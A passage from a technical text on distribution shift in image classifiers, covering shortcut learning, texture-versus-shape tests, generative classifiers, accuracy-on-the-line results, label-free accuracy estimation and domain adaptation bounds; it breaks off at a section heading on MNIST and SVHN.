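*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on held-out source images but fails under other conditions. The paper describes the possible rules as nested sets. Some rules fit the training images, some of those also work on new images from the source, and only some of those work on other distributions as the developer intended. An ordinary test set can expose a rule that only memorises the training images, but not a shortcut.

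In one demonstration, a small fully connected network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched the class. It could have used the shape, or the number of white pixels, since the stars were larger. But position is very easy for such a network to use, because one weighted sum of the pixels is enough, with positive weights in two opposite corners and negative weights in the other two.

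According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. So a shortcut depends on the network as well as the data. Convolution gives no comparable protection against a change in brightness or a reversal of contrast.

Photographs contain unintended shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, and networks often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One pneumonia classifier worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind rarely removes shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Researchers also build shortcuts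 into toy datasets on purpose, as in Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit is linked to its label.

### Texture against shape

The best-known claim about shortcuts in larger classifiers is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape. It comes from the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and other researchers published in 2019. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make images with the shape of one class and the texture of a second, such as a cat with elephant skin. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the design. The test has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures. Its result is a ratio:

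shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture, while people favoured shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes what the test measured. It objects that the texture pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the image than the shape class. It also objects that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

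Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 images in 16 classes. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of the same person's or network's accuracy on the originals.

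| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. They also argue that much of the weakness comes from the training method. The two ResNet-50 rows support this, since both use the same architecture.

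However, the comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it looks. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, with nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen further under shuffling partly because it is the more drastic change. They acknowledge that their methods reduce a feature rather than remove it, and may add artefacts such as edges between the shuffled pieces.

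Kim and colleagues find other faults in the 2019 test. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The test also considers only a preselected set of classes. When Kim and colleagues let networks answer with any ImageNet class, their accuracy on the cue-conflict images averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture, so most answers matched neither.

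Their replacement dataset has 6,000 images, each showing either shape or texture, from 20 classes that people can recognise by one or the other. Networks still did better on textures, averaging 63% compared with 46% on shapes. However, the shape and texture images come from different classes, so the gap may partly reflect which classes are easier.

The evidence indicates that convolutional networks with basic training lose far more accuracy than people when local structure changes, but it no longer supports the broader claim that convolutional networks classify by texture and ignore shape. The texture debate matters little for MNIST digits, because their strokes have almost no texture for a network to use.

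### Generative classifiers

If ordinary training stops looking for evidence once a shortcut works, a different training goal might help. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, test this idea. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label for a given image. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the distribution of images within each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

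p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x | y) p(y).

Li and colleagues estimate p(x | y) for images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. To classify a photograph, they add random noise to it and have the model predict that noise once for every possible class, with the class as an input. They repeat this with several noise samples and choose the class with the smallest average error. If the photograph shows a waterbird, the model should predict the noise best when the class input is "waterbird".

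A discriminative classifier can reach a low loss using the background alone. A generative model also has to account for the bird, because it must predict the whole image. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Gradients from comments that fitted the shortcut soon shrank almost to nothing in the discriminative model but did not shrink in the generative one. Training a discriminative model to also predict the text without knowing the label brought no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from modelling the text separately for each class.

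The table compares ordinary training, the best discriminative method that Li and colleagues tested, and their generative classifier. All figures are percentage accuracies under shift. For every dataset except Camelyon17, they are for the group of examples with the lowest accuracy, such as birds on an unusual background.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | Best discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
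| Waterbirds | Land or water bird | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier scores highest on all five, although its lead on CelebA is only half a point. In-distribution accuracy also rose on three datasets. It fell slightly on CelebA, from 92.4% to 91.2%, and sharply on CivilComments, from 90.6% to 79.8%.

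Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so their results do not show whether the advantage would remain against classifiers pretrained on large image collections. The image models also had 395 million weights, while the ResNet-50 they were compared with had 26 million. Size is unlikely to explain the advantage on Waterbirds, because larger discriminative networks did no better there.

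The greatest practical drawback is the computation needed at prediction time. With ten classes and 100 noise samples, a diffusion classifier would need 1,000 passes through the network for a single image. Li and colleagues consider the computation currently required impractical. In a simplified setting with normally distributed features, they also found that the generative method did better when the genuine feature varied little within each class and worse when it varied more.

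None of the five datasets contains digits, and the two-pixel example gives a reason for doubt about them. Suppose a generative model treats c and b as independent normal variables with the same variance σ² in both classes. The mean of (c, b) is (255, 0) for a 1 and (0, 0) for a 0. If the two classes are equally common, the model compares

log p(x | 1) − log p(x | 0) = (510c − 65,025) / (2σ²)

The background b cancels because its mean is the same in both classes. The model predicts "1" if c is above 127.5, which is nearly the same as the brightness rule, and it gets every negative wrong. Modelling the whole image helps when the training images contain evidence that a discriminative classifier would ignore, but it cannot supply a kind of variation that the training images lack.

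### Misleading features and missing features

A cow classifier that relies on grass may give a wrong answer because it has learned a spurious feature, which indicates the wrong class in the new image. An MNIST network given a dark digit on a bright wall may also give a wrong answer, but possibly because it has learned no feature that indicates the class of such an image.

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature makes errors when that feature points to the wrong class. The brightness rule scores 0% on negatives, far below guessing, and classifiers trained on Waterbirds fail mainly on birds shown against the other class's usual background. If a classifier lacks useful features, its accuracy will probably be not far above guessing, and its internal features will hardly separate the classes.

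In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured this separation between classes in networks trained on ImageNet. For each class, they recorded how often each connection in a layer made a large contribution, then calculated how much these frequencies differed between classes. In ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.227 on ImageNet photographs but 0.078 on ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of the same kinds of object. In InceptionV3, it fell from 0.365 to 0.064. The averages are not strictly comparable because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the classes, and the measure does not show that poor separation caused the errors. Still, one would expect such a drop if many learned features stop being informative on unfamiliar images.

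The failure on SVHN seems to be mainly a problem of missing features. MNIST's black background is the same for all ten digits, so it predicts no label and is not a spurious feature. But the network never had to find a digit against any other background during training. This explanation fits both its low accuracy on SVHN, which is not far above that of always answering "1", and the separate groups on Ganin and Lempitsky's maps.

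Misleading features probably add to the errors. In MNIST, brightness at a given place predicts the digit, but a dark digit on a light wall reverses that relation. Neighbouring digits can also mislead the network. The large gain from random intensity changes fits both explanations, because images with inverted brightness break the link between brightness and label and supply the bright backgrounds that MNIST lacks.

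A more direct test would keep the feature extractor trained on MNIST fixed and train only a new last layer on labelled SVHN images. High accuracy would mean that the extractor had learned useful features but the old last layer had used them wrongly, while low accuracy would mean that the extractor had not learned them.

The remedy depends on whether the training data contains exceptions to the rule. A developer who finds that a cow classifier relies on grass can give more weight to the few training photographs of cows on beaches. MNIST has no dark digits on light backgrounds, so the missing variation has to come from altered copies of the digits, images from the target dataset, or another collection.

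## Measuring and predicting accuracy under shift in larger classifiers

Classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs lose accuracy even on new photographs that researchers collected in nearly the same way as the originals. The collapse in accuracy from MNIST to SVHN could be an extreme case, because the two datasets come from such different sources.

### A second test set for ImageNet

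Unlike MNIST, ImageNet had no known reserve of unreleased test images, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr, using only those uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers then followed the original instructions to check whether each photograph showed the intended class. The new test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 photographs. Recht and colleagues also made a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10.

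Every classifier tested did worse on the new images, losing 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance cannot explain these losses, because the 95% margin for 10,000 images is at most ±1 point. Overuse of the old test images is a more plausible explanation, but the results count against it. Developers had tuned their networks on those images for almost ten years, which could have inflated the scores. If it had, the newest networks, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most. Instead, they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the order of the networks hardly changed.

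The remaining explanation is a shift between the two test sets. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool. The new photographs were therefore probably a little harder than the old ones, despite the effort to match them. This small difference in selection lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

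### Test sets for larger shifts

Other test sets change the images on purpose. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, describe the most common ones for ImageNet classifiers:

| Test set | What the images show | ImageNet classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from the same procedure | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-C | The original test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions | 1,000 |
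| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, toys and video-game images | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a leading classifier of the time got wrong | 200 |
| ObjectNet | Objects from unusual viewpoints | 113 |

ImageNet-C has 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Papers score it differently, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. The original protocol divides a network's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, while *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses average accuracy. Yu and colleagues use only the strongest level.

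WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practical use. In iWildCam, the classifier identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, where the angle, lighting and background differ. In FMoW, the satellite images used for training date from 2002 to 2013, and the test images from 2016 to 2018. In Camelyon17, the classifier looks for tumour tissue in slides from a new hospital, which may stain and scan its slides differently.

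Recent networks still lose a lot of accuracy on several of the ImageNet sets. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) study artificial training images but also report baselines trained only on real photographs. One is a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes with 500 photographs each, and another uses the full training set. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
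|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 30.8 | 25.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.3 | 2.5 |

Accuracy still drops by about 11 points on ImageNet-V2 and by more than 50 on sketches. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs misclassifies roughly three quarters or more of the sketches. The rows are not strictly comparable, because ImageNet-R contains only 19 of the 100 classes and ImageNet-A only 15.

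Scores on ImageNet-A need to be interpreted differently because its makers selected the images for being hard. If a network has 77% accuracy on an ordinary test set and someone keeps only the 23% of images it got wrong, its accuracy on that selection is 0% by construction, even though the images were made in the same way. A different network will get some of them right, but it will still score far below its usual accuracy if it tends to make the same mistakes. The 4.3% therefore shows that a ResNet-50 shares many errors with an earlier classifier, and is not an estimate of its accuracy on naturally occurring photographs from a new source.

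### The accuracy line

Networks that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues summarised the relation with a straight line, in percentage points:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how widely such lines occur. They trained more than 3,000 models, from convolutional networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on source images.

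A straight line in percentages cannot hold over the whole range. The formula above gives −9.1% for a classifier that scores 10% on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues therefore put both accuracies on the probit scale:

z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

The probit scale converts an accuracy a to the value z for which Φ(z) = a, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, so a small change in accuracy there can be a large step on the scale.

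In percentage points, the accuracy of the five MNIST networks of French and colleagues varied far more on SVHN than on MNIST. On the probit scale the standard deviations are similar, roughly 0.09 on SVHN and 0.07 on MNIST, because a one-point difference in accuracy is a much larger probit difference at 99.6% than at 25%. Converting to the probit scale does not remove the extra variation that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated photographs, which is still more than twenty times the variation on ordinary ones.

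The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' fits. R² is the share of the variation in probit-transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later reproduction of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
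| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Models fall very close to most of these lines, although not to the last one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training for longer, on more data or with different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The lines lie below the diagonal on which both accuracies would be equal, so even a good model loses accuracy under the shift. Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and its reproductions.

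They offer a simplified model of how a line can arise. Each image is a vector x of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, x is normally distributed with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with the weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. This product has mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the probit accuracy is

z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

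Now the shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these into the formula gives the new probit accuracy:

z′ = (α/γ) z + (β/(γσ)) (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, so the last term is close to zero and every linear classifier lies near a line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

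The result depends on Δ being independent of θ. If the shift targets something the classifier relies on, the last term can be large. The linear relationship can also fail when the noise covariance changes shape. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Adding independent noise to each pixel gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise with the same pixel correlations as CIFAR-10 images raised it to 0.93, as the model predicts.

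### Effective robustness

If accuracy under shift rises with in-distribution accuracy, a high score on ImageNet-V2 may only mean that a network is good at ImageNet. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution accuracy, using a line fitted to models trained only on source data.

The ResNet-50 that Bartkowiak and colleagues trained on all 1,000 classes scores 76.7% on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 1.11 × 76.7 − 20.2 = 64.9% on ImageNet-V2. The network scores 65.2%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, well within the sampling margin. The best network in the 2019 comparison scored 72.2% on ImageNet-V2, seven points higher, but the line predicts 71.8% for it, so its effective robustness is also close to zero.

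A change in training can also improve accuracy under shift without improving ordinary accuracy. When Bartkowiak and colleagues added 1.28 million images from their adapted image generator to the real training set, accuracy on ImageNet changed from 76.7% to 76.5%, but accuracy on sketches rose from 24.4% to 27.7%. Models pretrained on web images can lie much further above the line that relates ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift.

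### Exceptions to the line

Camelyon17 shows no clear linear relationship between accuracy on slides from the training hospitals and accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Among Miller and colleagues' models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is random guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of these models would be safe to use at another hospital.

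The relation between source and target accuracy can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to cause this reversal, and that spurious features can also contribute.

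A small calculation shows how a spurious feature can do this. Suppose a genuine feature gives the right label for 80% of images in both source and target, while a spurious feature is right for 90% in the source but only 10% in the target. A classifier follows the spurious feature on a randomly chosen share w of the images and the genuine feature on the rest. Its accuracies in per cent are

source accuracy = 80 + 10w

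target accuracy = 80 − 70w

Target accuracy falls by seven points for each point gained on the source. A developer who picks the model with the best source accuracy will pick w = 1, which has 90% accuracy on the source and 10% on the target. Li and colleagues' generative classifier showed a milder version of this trade-off on toxic comments.

Teney and colleagues point out that many studies choose their final models by source accuracy. When source accuracy is inversely related to accuracy under shift, these studies necessarily miss the models that do best under shift, and may wrongly conclude that no method helps.

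On some shifted test sets, accuracy rises almost linearly with accuracy on the original test set, so any improvement in ordinary accuracy also looks like an improvement in robustness. Such a test set can show whether a classifier stays accurate on newly collected data, but it is a poor test of whether a training method has stopped the classifier from relying on a spurious feature. Testing that requires data where the feature no longer predicts the label or predicts the wrong one.

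The tight lines and the reversals come from different shifts, so they don't contradict each other. We can't infer from them how common each pattern is in practice, because researchers chose these datasets rather than sampling them from real uses of classifiers. A developer who expects a line should check for it on labelled images from at least one similar shift.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

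A developer often has unlabelled target images and wants to know how accurate an existing classifier is on them. The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence, where its confidence on an image is its highest softmax probability. This average equals the accuracy if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise for every other value.

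A classifier that is well calibrated on the source may be poorly calibrated on the target. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, note that modern networks can be overconfident and that corrupted images can make this more visible. The softmax function calculates confidence only from the differences between class scores and does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data. With two classes, a difference of 3 always gives a confidence of about 95%, whether the image is a digit or a photograph of a brick.

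Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates target accuracy by applying a threshold to the classifier's confidence. The developer uses labelled held-out source images to choose the threshold, so that the share of these images with confidence above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target images with confidence above the same threshold.

This made-up example has ten source images and ten target images, with each set sorted by confidence. The developer does not have the last column.

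| Source confidence | Correct? | Target confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.98 | yes |
| 0.98 | yes | 0.94 | no |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.83 | yes |
| 0.93 | yes | 0.69 | no |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.66 | no |
| 0.86 | no | 0.61 | yes |
| 0.81 | yes | 0.55 | no |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.48 | no |
| 0.60 | no | 0.42 | no |

The classifier gets eight of the ten source images right, so the threshold must leave eight source images above it. Any value between 0.70 and 0.81 does this, such as 0.75. Four of the ten target images have a confidence above 0.75, which gives an estimated accuracy of 40%, the same as the true accuracy. Using the average confidence on the target images as the estimate would give 70.4%, which is far too high.

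One can also correct the average confidence for its error on the source. Average confidence falls by 16.5 points, from 86.9% on the source to 70.4% on the target. If accuracy falls by the same amount, it goes from 80% to 63.5%. This estimate, called the difference of confidences, is better than 70.4% here but still much too high.

ATC does not identify which answers are wrong. In the example, the image with confidence 0.94 is above the threshold but wrong, and the one with 0.61 is below it but right. The two mistakes cancel. In general,

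estimate − accuracy = (share above the threshold and wrong) − (share below it and right)

The developer chose the threshold so that, on the source, the share of images with confidence above it equals the share classified correctly. The ATC estimate is right on the target only if these shares are equal there too. If the classifier had also been wrong on the target images with confidences 0.98, 0.88 and 0.83, its accuracy would be 10%, but the ATC estimate would still be 40%.

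A third approach compares the predictions of several models. Two models agree on an image if they predict the same class, so measuring agreement requires no labels. The developer measures how often each pair agrees on source images and on target images, then fits a line through these rates on the probit scale. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line. Suppose the line is z′ = 0.9z − 0.5, where z and z′ are the source and target rates on the probit scale, and one model has a source accuracy of 90%. Then z is 1.28, z′ is 0.65, and the estimated target accuracy is 74%. The estimate will be too high if the models learned the same spurious feature, because they will then agree on wrong answers.

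### How well the estimates rank models

In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, 27 of them with images, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well a method ranked the models by target accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right, around 0 if it is unrelated to the true order, and −1 if it is reversed. Many earlier papers had ranked only models with the same architecture and reported correlations above 0.95. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which is harder and closer to the choice a developer faces.

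| Test images | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
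| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

ATC and agreement do very well on artificial corruptions and several of the ImageNet sets. On Camelyon17, agreement tends to rank the better models lower. None of the ten methods exceeded 0.7 on iWildCam, CelebA or a second collection of wildlife photographs.

The CelebA result plausibly arises because most blond people in that dataset are women. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks learn this link and then reject blond men with high confidence, which breaks any method that treats confidence as a sign of correctness. To check whether small subgroups are difficult in themselves, they also ranked models separately within each class of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They found no similar failure there, which suggests that the spurious feature caused the failure on CelebA.

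A high rank correlation in the table does not mean that the accuracy estimates are right. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 30 points would still have a rank correlation of 1. Recht and colleagues found that ranking models by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy gives almost the right order on ImageNet-V2. The table's ten methods do not include source accuracy, so the table does not show how much the unlabelled target images improve on that ranking.

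### Predictions from source images alone

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score that needs no target images at all. It compares the classifier's output probabilities for pairs of source images. Let SV be the average squared distance between the outputs for two images of the same class, and AV the average for two images of different classes. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

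STAMP = 1 − SV/AV

If SV is 0.2 and AV is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A high score means the outputs depend mainly on the class and little on other differences between images. For chest X-rays, Mahbub and Biswas used two images of the same patient instead of two of the same class.

They tested 27 ImageNet models after adjusting each model's confidence on held-out source images. The score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet and at least 0.905 on four other test sets, including ImageNet-A, -R and -C. They also removed the part of the correlation that ImageNet accuracy explains, which ODP-Bench did not do. The remaining correlation ranged from 0.66 on ImageNet-C to about 0.94 on ObjectNet, so the score seems to contain information that ImageNet accuracy does not.

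The results varied more for 44 chest X-ray models. These models give 14 separate yes-or-no probabilities, and Mahbub and Biswas measured how well these rank ill patients above healthy ones, rather than the share of correct answers. The correlation was about 0.85 on three collections from other hospitals but only 0.31 on a fourth, which has labels for pneumonia alone. It rose to 0.66 when the score used only the pneumonia output. On average across the X-ray collections, STAMP ranked the models much better than ATC or agreement did, though neither ATC nor agreement was designed for this task.

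A score computed only from source data gives a single ranking of models, which can't be correct for every target. If model A is better on sketches and model B is better on blurred photographs, the ranking must be wrong for one of those targets. STAMP's high correlations therefore also reflect how similar the model rankings are across the chosen test sets.

Nakai and colleagues compared many source-only measures on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, including how sharply the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. The measures' usefulness depended strongly on the kind of test images and the architecture, and those that worked on ordinary test images were not reliably useful on corrupted ones. In their main selection test, they looked for a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy under corruption, but a model can have a small gap simply because both accuracies are low.

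### Why every estimate needs an assumption

The two-pixel classifier shows why no method can avoid this problem. The brightness rule and the contrast rule agree on every light-on-black training image. On the same unlabelled negatives, the brightness rule's accuracy is 0% if the correct labels follow contrast, as they do for human readers, but would be 100% if the labels followed brightness.

The developer has the same classifier, labelled source images and unlabelled negatives in both cases. Any estimator must therefore give the same accuracy estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them, however many unlabelled negatives the developer has.

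The methods above would fail in this example without warning. The centre pixel of a negative is either 0 or 255, as in the training images, so a classifier that uses only this pixel is as confident as before, and ATC would estimate 100% accuracy. Several copies of the brightness rule would agree on every image. STAMP would be about 1 for both rules, because each gives the same output for all training images of one class.

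To work, an estimator must assume something that rules out one of the two cases. ATC assumes that confident errors and unconfident correct answers remain equally common, and the agreement method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. Mahbub and Biswas assume, among other things, that the labelling rule stays the same and that the shift is limited in size. These assumptions may be reasonable for a given shift, but unlabelled target images cannot confirm them.

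A small labelled sample from the target avoids these assumptions. If a developer labels 200 randomly chosen house numbers and the MNIST network gets 25% of them right, the margin of error is 2√(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about ±6 percentage points. That is too coarse to choose between two similar models, but precise enough to show that the network's accuracy on house numbers is far below its 99% on MNIST.

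## What theory says about error on a new distribution

Estimating a classifier's accuracy on a new distribution from unlabelled images requires an assumption about the shift, and learning theory tries to state which assumptions are enough. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known result, an upper bound on the target error in terms of three quantities. A developer can estimate two of them without target labels.

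### The bound and its three terms

Let H be the class of classifiers that training could return, for example every possible setting of one network's weights. For each classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach, and h* is the classifier that reaches it. The remaining term contains the HΔH-distance (read "H delta H"), which compares how often two classifiers disagree on the source and on the target:

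d(S, T) = 2 max | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

The maximum runs over all pairs h and h′ in H, so the distance lies between 0 and 2. It is large if H contains two classifiers that give the same answers on source images but different answers on target images, and we cannot use source labels to choose between two such classifiers.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If h is wrong about an image, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Suppose h misclassifies 1% of source images and h* misclassifies 2%. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3% of source images. If the distance is 0.2, their disagreement can be at most 10 percentage points higher on the target, so they disagree on at most 13% of target images. If h* misclassifies 6% of target images, h misclassifies at most 13% + 6% = 19% of them. The formula gives the same bound, 1% + 10% + (2%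 + 6%) = 19%.

Ben-David and colleagues prove the bound for two classes. The argument above also works for ten classes, because it depends only on whether two labels are equal.

The two-pixel classifier shows how loose the bound can be. Let H contain only the brightness rule and the contrast rule. They agree on every light-on-black image and disagree on every negative, so the distance is 2. The contrast rule makes no mistakes on either kind of image, so λ is 0. The bound for both rules is therefore 0 + 1 + 0, or 100%, although the true error on negatives is 100% for the brightness rule and 0% for the contrast rule. Two rules with the same source error always get the same bound, because the formula uses no other information about the individual classifier.

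### Estimating the distance with a domain classifier

Nobody can compare all pairs of networks, but there is a practical substitute. The developer labels every source image 0 and every target image 1, ignores the digits, and trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If it has an error rate of e on equal numbers of source and target images, the estimated distance is

2(1 − 2e)

To see why, let A be the set of images that this domain classifier assigns to the target. Its error is e = ½[P_S(A) + 1 − P_T(A)], so 1 − 2e equals P_T(A) − P_S(A), the difference in A's probability under the two distributions. The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier makes no errors (e = 0).

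Estimating the HΔH-distance requires a domain classifier that can mark out any region on which two classifiers in H disagree. Researchers usually train a simpler one, often linear, and even the best linear classifier is computationally intractable to find in general. A high error therefore does not prove that the distance is small, because a better domain classifier might separate the collections easily.

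Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier version of the theory, measured the distance on a language task. Their program labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. It learned from financial news and then had to label biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways to represent the words:

| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated distance | Target error (%) |
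|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1 |
| Features linked through words common to both | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6 |

A distance of 1.796 corresponds to a domain classifier that misclassifies about 5% of the examples. The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it also discarded much of the information the program needed to label words, and it had the highest target error. A small distance helps only if the source error also stays low.

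Even together, these two terms may not predict which method does better. Saito and colleagues used a linear classifier on the features of their image networks to estimate the distance between source and target. Domain-adversarial training, which trains the feature extractor to make source and target hard to tell apart, lowered this distance much more than their own method did, yet their own method was more accurate. They suggest the joint error, λ, as the explanation. λ is constant for fixed features, but it changes as a network learns new ones, and nobody can measure it without target labels.

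### The bound for MNIST and SVHN

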